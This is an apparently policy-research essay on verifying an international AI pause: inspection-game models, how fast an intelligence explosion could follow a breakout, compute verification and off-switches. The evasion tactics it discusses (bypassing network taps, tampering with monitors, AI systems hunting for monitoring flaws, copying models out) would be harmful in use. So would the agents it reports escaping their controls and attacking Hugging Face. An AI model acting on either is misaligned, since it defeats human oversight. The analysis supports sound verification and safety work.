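| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | none | 6.0 | 1.7 | never |
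| 100% | none | 4.4 | 1.2 | never |

The follower is six months behind in every row. If it has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had when doing the same work. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. At half the baseline cost, an agreement between two such countries could begin, but by Gan's formulas it could no longer be supported after about five months.

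If the two countries are also equal in capability, a violator is ahead from its first day of secret work, and monitoring cannot detect the violation before then. Whether an agreement is supportable therefore depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement is supportable until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, it is never supportable at the baseline cost.

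### Older inspection games

Mathematicians have modelled inspectors and violators since the early 1960s, at first to study how to verify a nuclear test ban. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sorts the models into two groups. In "playing for time" games, a violator gains more the longer the violation goes undetected. In "critical time" games, the inspector succeeds only if they find the violation within a set period. The illegal CFC-11 production resembles a "playing for time" game, since the harm accumulated. A nuclear breakout and a secret advance in Gan's model both resemble "critical time" games.

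A simple playing-for-time game shows that faster detection does not always need more inspections. An inspector visits a plant once during the year, and a thorough year-end check finds any violation. If the visit always comes at mid-year, a violator can start just afterwards and go undetected for six months. If the inspector randomizes the date in the best way, a violator can go undetected for at most 12/e months on average, or about 4.4 months. The inspector then never visits later than about seven and a half months into the year, because the year-end check will soon catch any violation that starts after that.

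*Playing for time* (2005), by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, describes an inspection game in which both sides can change their plans during the year and the violator's gain is proportional to the detection delay. Each month that inspectors cut from the delay therefore reduces the gain by the same amount, which is not true of a critical-time game.

The deterrence condition in the critical-time games matches Gan's. Relative to complying, a violator gains d if it succeeds and loses b if inspectors catch it in time. In a model by Canty, Avenhaus and a colleague, a party complies if the chance of timely detection is greater than d/(b + d). With Gan's payoffs, d is 0.7 and b is 1.5, so the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Gan adds a window that shrinks as compute grows and a limit on how much monitoring the parties will buy.

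This literature also judges inspections by whether they deter violations. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) counts a violation as deterred if the violator can expect to gain less from it than from complying. By that standard, inspections can succeed even if they would miss two-thirds of all attempts. The standard seems reasonable for a plant operator who might divert a little material and will be inspected again next year. It is harder to accept for a single breakout that could decide who controls advanced AI, because the other country may not get a second chance.

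Many of the older games include false alarms, which Gan leaves out. Every finding in Gan's model is true and both sides believe it. Suppose instead that monitoring produced one convincing but false finding every ten years on average, and that the leader restarted whenever it got one. An agreement to pause for 36 months would then have a 26% chance of collapsing even though nobody had cheated. Raising m by accepting weaker evidence would make such a collapse more likely.

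Inspectors can benefit from publicly committing to a strategy. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) analyses an inspector who announces a strategy and must follow it. Avenhaus and Krieger add that where false alarms are unavoidable, such a commitment can persuade a party to comply when it would otherwise have committed a violation. An AI agreement could include such a commitment by publishing how often inspectors will visit and what evidence will end the pause, while keeping the dates of visits secret.

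### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The dates when cooperation ends depend heavily on the payoffs. Suppose control over advanced AI is worth 8 to each country instead of 4. Complying is then worth 4.3, an unanswered breakout 6.4 and a race 2.2, so inspectors need a 50% chance of timely detection, up from 32%. At the same monitoring cost, the agreement lasts until about month 11. The cost of 27 and the equal division of control are also invented. If the leader expected to win 60% of control in a race, the follower would have less reason to cooperate, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9.

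Gan also replaced the mild catastrophe risks in the payoffs with the much higher ones from the simulations. When a race is 80% likely to end in catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no monitoring can deter a breakout. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement is supportable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that neither country will pay for monitoring beyond the first few days. Month 18.9 is therefore best treated as an illustration rather than a date to plan a treaty around.

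The finding that catch-up time shrinks is more robust because it does not depend on the payoffs. Gan proves that catch-up time falls towards zero for any follower that does some research of its own, as long as the follower's research capacity keeps growing exponentially and the leader stays frozen. The speed of the fall depends on how fast compute grows. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last supportable month moves from 18.9 to 10.9. Doubling the length of a full-speed run from Automated Coder to TED-AI hardly changes that month.

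The leader might cheat too. Gan assigns it a fixed window of 12 months, although its compute grows like the follower's. Suppose a breakout by the leader becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as it would in the first 12 months of full-speed development. The follower's time to respond then falls to 7.0 months after a year and 3.9 after two, and the agreement ends in month 12.4. If the leader must reach TED-AI before its advantage is decisive, the agreement still ends in month 18.9.

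The model also assumes that a secret programme runs at the follower's normal full speed and is no easier to find than a small one. A government might instead hide its work by using only some of its chips, which would take longer. By Gan's formula, a rival with as much compute as the leader would need eight months to catch up, instead of 4.4, if it secretly used a quarter of that compute. Whether that is a better plan depends on how much harder the smaller programme is to detect, which the model does not estimate.

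The most serious doubt is whether T should be defined as the time the follower takes to catch up. In the baseline, a follower that starts cheating on the first day passes the leader's frozen AI after a year. But the leader still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6, even if it notices nothing and waits the full 36 months. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow, while the leader restarts with three years' worth of additional chips. If the aim is to reach TED-AI first, a breakout by this follower fails whether or not anyone detects it. Catching up is decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example to attack the leader's data centres or to force concessions.

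That reassurance doesn't hold if the follower has as much compute as the leader. By the same equations, the follower would reach TED-AI about 20 months after it started cheating, 16 months before the leader's scheduled restart. Once it had caught up, it would advance as fast as the leader could, so a leader that restarted after that point would never regain its lead. The leader would therefore have to detect the cheating and respond within the 4.4 months the follower needs to catch up.

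## Violations in declared data centres and the speed of a response

Gan's catch-up times range from a year down to little more than a month. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argued in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) that a violator under Plan A might be much faster than that, and could break the agreement in data centres that inspectors already watch.

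Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop most progress in AI software around 2030, when AI systems are nearly able to take over AI research, but they would keep building data centres. Davidson compares this to piling up tinder near a fire, because if either government later broke the deal and let its AI systems improve themselves, those systems would have far more chips than they would have had in 2030.

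### From a year to fourteen hours

The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own figures. In its scenario, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years of fivefold growth multiply the stock by 125, which Davidson rounds to 100. A fourth year of fivefold growth, followed by six years in the middle of the slower range, multiplies it by about another 80, or roughly 100 again.

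Davidson then uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the explosion would have taken L days in 2030 and compute has since grown tenfold n times, it takes

L / 5^n days.

By 2033, n is 2 and the explosion is 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year takes about 15 days. By 2040, n is 4 and the explosion is 625 times as fast, so it takes 14 hours. If that is the breakout time (T), the 30 days that the Iran deal gave the Security Council would already be too long in 2033, and even a one-day response would be too slow in 2040.

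The violator wouldn't need all its chips, because 1% of the compute available in 2040 is still 100 times the amount available in 2030. If its share of the world total matched the leading project's share in 2030, it could secretly divert 1% of its chips and finish in two weeks.

Plan A's openness adds to the danger, because a violator could immediately adopt all the published methods that the governments had judged too dangerous to use. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to attempt a violation. If 20 projects each had a 1% chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one cheated would be 18%.

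How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99% likely to end in extinction loses little if the race speeds up. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, because they think a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, has more to lose, since Plan A would end the shortage.

### How long would an explosion take?

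Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a lower figure for the effect of compute in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a website about law and national security. He guessed that ten times the compute would make research about three times as fast, not five. Gan assumes that research speed doubles with every fourfold rise in compute, which gives a similar figure of 3.2 times for a tenfold rise. Kokotajlo also thought that, without extra compute, getting from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take a few months to a year. The table combines these figures.

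| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Length with 2030 compute | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 months | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 5 times | 3 months | 4 days | 3½ hours |
| 3 times | 12 months | 41 days | 4½ days |
| 3 times | 3 months | 10 days | 27 hours |

Changing the first number from five to three makes T in 2040 nearly eight times as long. Nobody has measured that number for AI systems that do research by themselves, because no such systems exist yet.

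The starting length is just as uncertain. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an older forecast from Situational Awareness, predicted that automated researchers would improve algorithms by more than five orders of magnitude in a year, which is ten years of progress at the usual pace of half an order of magnitude a year. This forecast and Kokotajlo's are judgements about the same unobserved event, so their rough agreement is weak evidence for either.

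Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute. Their model assumes that spending on compute drives better algorithms, so slower growth in compute would slow AI progress in proportion. They add limited experimental evidence. But because the model's assumptions exclude an explosion driven by software alone, it cannot show that one is impossible.

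Even if a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion, that would be little comfort, because Plan A supplies the missing compute. By the same formula, an explosion that would take ten years in 2030 because of the shortage would take about five months in 2033 and six days in 2040.

A better reason to doubt the 14 hours is that some research takes time however many chips are available. A reader makes this objection in the discussion of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If an experiment takes a week, a researcher who needs the result must wait a week. Another reader applies the point to current AI systems, which can produce ideas very quickly but learn difficult new skills only when developers retrain them.

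Even a little unavoidable waiting changes the result. If s is the share of the original year that extra compute cannot shorten, and k is the speed-up of everything else, the explosion takes 365 × (s + (1 − s)/k) days.

| Share that cannot be shortened | Length in 2033 (k = 25) | Length in 2040 (k = 625) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
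| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |

With 5% unavoidable waiting, T in 2040 is nearly three weeks. AI researchers might find ways to wait less, for example by trying a hundred variants at once instead of one after another. But to finish in a day, they would have to do this for almost every slow step and do it well the first time. A T of several days to several weeks therefore seems more plausible than one of several hours, though even several weeks is far shorter than any response described so far.

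A violator might also gain a great deal without an intelligence explosion. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a report on what could follow human-level AI. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese press account, the report argues that growth in compute alone could produce superintelligence even if each model stayed at human level, though it also describes six obstacles. A thousand copies that multiply tenfold every year become 100 million in five years. Under Plan A, the stock of chips would grow from enough to run 10,000 copies in 2030 to enough to run 100 million by 2040. A violator could put its share of them to work on a forbidden project at once.

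### What laboratories reported in 2026

AI already speeds up AI research, but people disagree about how much, even within one company. In October 2026 Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and more organisational investment.

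On November 29 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His statement and the October report can both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to each new model without making progress faster than its earlier trend. He may also have been describing changes since October. He gave no figure, so the October report is more informative.

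Anthropic estimated in the summer that the speed-up was significant but probably less than twofold, which is consistent with this. Research that still needs people at most steps cannot run 25 times as fast, however many chips it has. The fast-breakout argument concerns systems that have replaced those people, so the 2026 reports mostly show that the danger had not yet arrived. Google gave some credit to extra compute, which is weak evidence that a shortage of chips was limiting research. That would favour a higher estimate of the speed-up per tenfold rise in compute.

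### Monitoring data centres that inspectors know about

With T measured in days, inspectors cannot rely on visits. They would need equipment in each data centre that records what the chips do and reveals a forbidden use within hours.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A divides data centres into two kinds. The first only serves customers, and limits on the connections between its chips make it very inefficient for training. Companies do their research and training in the second, where auditors from several countries watch and the operators publish what they do.

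The limits work because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to it. If each rack of chips could send out only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 hours. Developers can train with fewer and smaller exchanges, so the limits would slow a violator but might not stop it.

A second layer of monitoring would check the computing itself. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from June, proposes a system that inspectors could quickly add to existing data centres. It would work as follows:

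1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the data that enters and leaves the machines.
2. The operator commits to a record of each computation, so that it cannot change the record later.
3. Inspectors pick a few records at random.
4. A computer with no connection to the outside re-runs those computations and compares the results. The isolation protects the operator's secrets.

Random checks can detect large violations very quickly. Suppose a data centre produces a billion records an hour and inspectors check one in a million. If 1% of the records are false, the inspectors would pick about ten false ones an hour, typically finding the first within six minutes. If only 0.01% are false, finding one would take about ten hours on average. But by the earlier arithmetic, a project using 0.01% of the compute available in 2040 would have no more compute than a 2030 project, so its explosion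 would again take a year. The sampling rate is invented, but for projects of both sizes, inspectors would find a false record in much less time than the violation takes.

So the weak point is probably evasion rather than the number of checks. A violator would try to send data around the taps, tamper with the equipment or disguise forbidden work as permitted work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) presents a method for an operator to prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared work, but the method does not show whether the declared work obeys the rules.

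Training is also harder to check than answers to users. In the discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a critic accepts that inspectors could re-run an answer fairly easily. But each training step starts from the state left by the previous one, so inspectors need a copy of that state to re-run the step. For a large model, the copy takes up several terabytes.

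The working paper invites other researchers to say where they disagree with its threats and methods, a sign that the work is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a field that is developing components and pilots. One goal is to prove that a set of chips is being used only to answer users and not to train models. The page for *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting about such proofs, predicts demand from AI developers and governments that would slow down only if their rivals did. Detection within hours looks technically possible at a known site, but nobody has shown that it works against a government that controls the building.

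This kind of evidence could also shorten the detection delay (D), because a false record that engineers from both countries can re-run would be harder to dispute than the wind models in the CFC-11 case. But governments would have to agree in advance that such a record proves a violation, because a two-week explosion leaves no time for an expert panel.

### Destroying the data centres

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A's last resort "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its new ones in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless they received regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country.

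Kokotajlo told Lawfare that placing data centres near a rival, with built-in switches, is a fail-safe that Plan A could do without, at greater risk. If the deal collapsed, he expects that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, which could start a world war. The nearby locations and switches would let them knock out the data centres with less fighting. An owner about to lose its data centre would probably wreck the chips rather than let the rival take them.

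Each country would keep a stock of chips equal to the one it had before the deal, so destruction would be a restorative response in Iklé's sense. It would also lengthen T. With only the old chips, an explosion that took 14 hours would again take about a year, unless the violator had already made progress and saved it.

Forethought doubts that this would work, for three reasons. First, detection might be too slow or unreliable. A violator could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. It could also keep copying its improved model out of the data centre, perhaps within hours, so destroying the building would come too late to cancel the gain. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to search for flaws in the monitoring, but admits that the people who strengthen the monitoring have to search for them.

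Second, destroying the data centre might take too long. The violator could disable the off-switches beforehand and fly in troops to defend the site. Banning a country's forces from the area around its own data centres would help. A third power makes this harder. If Europe also reached the frontier, some of its data centres might be within reach of China but not of the United States, which would then have to trust China to destroy them.

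Hardware could shorten this step. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent security circuits into every AI chip. Each circuit checks a digitally signed licence, and a fresh random number prevents anyone from reusing an old one. If each licence covered one hour of work, a chip would stop within an hour of the issuer refusing to renew its licence, and nobody would have to reach the building. An attacker would have to defeat the circuits in each chip separately. But manufacturers would have to build the circuits into new chips, so this would not help with chips already in use.

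Davidson worries most about the third problem, whether governments would be willing to punish a violator. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks first. Here, the same fear would stop a government from punishing a violator, because the violator would destroy that government's data centres in return. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them.

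Destruction would also worsen China's position. In the scenario, by 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. In the protected stocks, the shares are 80% and 8%, or ten to one. Destroying only the data centres would not be enough, because factories and robots could quickly replace them. The governments would also have to destroy the factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

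This third doubt seems the strongest, because better equipment can improve detection and shut-offs but cannot make leaders willing to ruin their country's economy. The parties to the Iran deal hesitated for six years over sanctions, which cost them far less. China might still act if its leaders believed that the American AI would soon escape human control or give the United States lasting dominance. But technical evidence would have to convince them within days, and Davidson notes that leaders and public opinion may have changed since the AI agreement was made.

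Others doubt that the arrangement would be stable even if nobody cheated. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable data centres do not necessarily create stability, and that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and would bargain over them. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another critic who cannot see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, but in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* he does not think getting them to accept would be especially hard if the project paid well enough. A separate critique of the AI Futures Project's plan finds much detail about how governments would watch and threaten each other, but almost none about how they would make joint decisions. That gap would lengthen the response time (R) when hours matter.

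### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also threaten each other's AI projects without any agreement. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could first secretly degrade its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Mowshowitz regards Plan A's mutual destruction as a version of this idea.

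Sabotage avoids the delay of persuading others, because a government can act on its own intelligence, as Israel did when it bombed the Syrian reactor almost four years before the IAEA reached a conclusion. If agents have already gained access to a rival's systems, R may be only hours. Covert damage to a training run would also lengthen T, because the developer would lose time before it understood what was wrong.

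According to Longterm Wiki's summary, critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy object that rivals may not be able to see what happens inside an AI project, that it is unclear what would justify an attack, and that an attack could escalate. They add that the comparison with nuclear deterrence may fail because a dangerous AI advance may not be as obvious as a nuclear strike. Defenders reply that the idea describes the situation states are already in, and that it can support cooperation and verification.

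The reply is partly right. States can sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and a verification agreement would give them better evidence before they acted. But the objection about visibility becomes stronger as explosions become shorter. Spies who might notice a year-long project could easily miss a two-week one in a data centre that already looked busy. Fear of missing it would push governments to attack earlier, on weaker evidence.

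### Automatic responses and false alarms

To solve the problem of willingness, Davidson suggests that, as chips accumulate, governments program highly reliable AI systems to bomb a data centre without human approval when they detect a violation. This would bring R close to zero, and a violator could not hope that its rival's leaders would be too afraid to strike.

It would also mean that every false alarm led to an attack. A system that checked 1,000 data centres once an hour for ten years would make about 88 million checks. To keep the chance of a false strike in that time below 1%, it could make no more than one error in 8.7 billion checks. If two independent systems had to agree before a strike, each would need an error rate of only about one in 93,000. But they might not be independent, since a faulty update or a deliberate attack could affect both.

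False alarms also weaken deterrence. The critic of the verification paper points out that random checks deter violations only if a positive result reliably indicates cheating. If the system raised a false alarm every ten years on average and a government cheated once every hundred, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. A country that expected punishment whether or not it complied would have less reason to comply.

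Companies have begun to automate milder responses. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents escaped their intended controls in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Axios adds that powerful systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down from a single point. A company that stops its own agents by mistake loses some work, which is less serious than the war a government might start by mistakenly bombing another country's data centre.

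For that reason, it makes sense to automate only responses that people can undo. If each alarm stopped the licences at one site for six hours, a site with one false alarm a month would lose less than 1% of its computing time. Leaders could decide about destruction while the chips were idle. The pause would also improve the evidence, because chips that kept running without a licence would show that someone had disabled the switch. It would not stop a violator that had prepared its defences well, but leaders would know sooner whether they faced one.

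An off-switch is risky because anyone who could block or forge the messages could stop a country's AI systems. By the 2030s, that might shut down much of its economy. Governments would probably want a short grace period before the chips stopped, and that period would count towards R.

### Lengthen T, shorten D or shorten R

Which remedy works depends on how short T becomes. The next table subtracts three response times from five values of T to show how long inspectors would have to establish a violation. One response time, 30 days, is the length of the Security Council stage of the Iran deal. The other two are illustrative: three days for leaders to order and carry out the destruction of a data centre, and one hour for licences to run out.

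| T | Left after a 30-day procedure | Left after 3 days | Left after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 months | almost 1 year | almost 1 year |
| 41 days | 11 days | 38 days | 41 days |
| 15 days | none | 12 days | 15 days |
| 4½ days | none | 1½ days | 4½ days |
| 14 hours | none | none | 13 hours |

Continuous monitoring is useful in every row, but it can't make up for a response that takes longer than T, and a prepared response is useless if nobody detects the violation. One reader of Forethought's post thinks good enough verification would solve most of the problems with mutual destruction. That seems right for the first problem and partly right for the second, but better verification would not resolve the question of willingness.

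Limiting compute instead keeps T long, which gives people more time to make mistakes, argue and decide. If the two countries stopped adding chips in 2030, an explosion that would have taken a year then would still take a year later, and even a slow diplomatic procedure could finish in time. Governments would also have fewer chips to watch.

The AI Futures Project would let compute grow partly because chips are easier to track than algorithms. Extra chips also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as using a large model that reasons in readable text instead of a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot follow. More capable AI systems could help with safety research during the pause. New data centres would let more companies and countries catch up, which the project wants in order to spread power more widely.

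Forethought accepts that progress through chips is probably safer in itself. But Davidson argues that people will have to learn to make unreadable systems safe at some point, and that less powerful, readable ones could help them do it. He would limit chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. To keep hidden projects from getting the new methods, companies would improve their security and prefer algorithms that need a lot of compute. They would also design software that runs badly on chips outside the licensed sites.

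Davidson is not sure whether progress through software or through more chips is safer, and one reader thinks software would be meaningfully worse. The main argument for limiting chips first is that it keeps options open. If software proved more dangerous, governments could lift the limit and build data centres, though this would take time. If they built the data centres first and then found that they could not detect violations or destroy data centres quickly, they would have to demolish very expensive equipment, and its owners would resist.

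A limit on chips would shift some of the risk from declared data centres to hidden ones. If all permitted progress came from algorithms, a secret project could use any that leaked, and the licensed sites would have a smaller advantage in compute. The estimate of about a 10% chance that a covert project succeeds assumes that regulators keep algorithmic progress slow, so it would not apply to Davidson's alternative.

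The two sides could also tie the growth of compute to response times measured in exercises. Inspectors could stage surprise violations and time the whole process, from the first forbidden computation to the moment the chips stopped. If D + R came to ten days in these exercises and an explosion would have taken a year in 2030, compute could grow about 170-fold before T fell to ten days under the fivefold estimate, or about 1,900-fold under Kokotajlo's threefold estimate. Because the gap is so wide, governments would do well to start near the lower figure and raise the limit only as exercises and research justified it.
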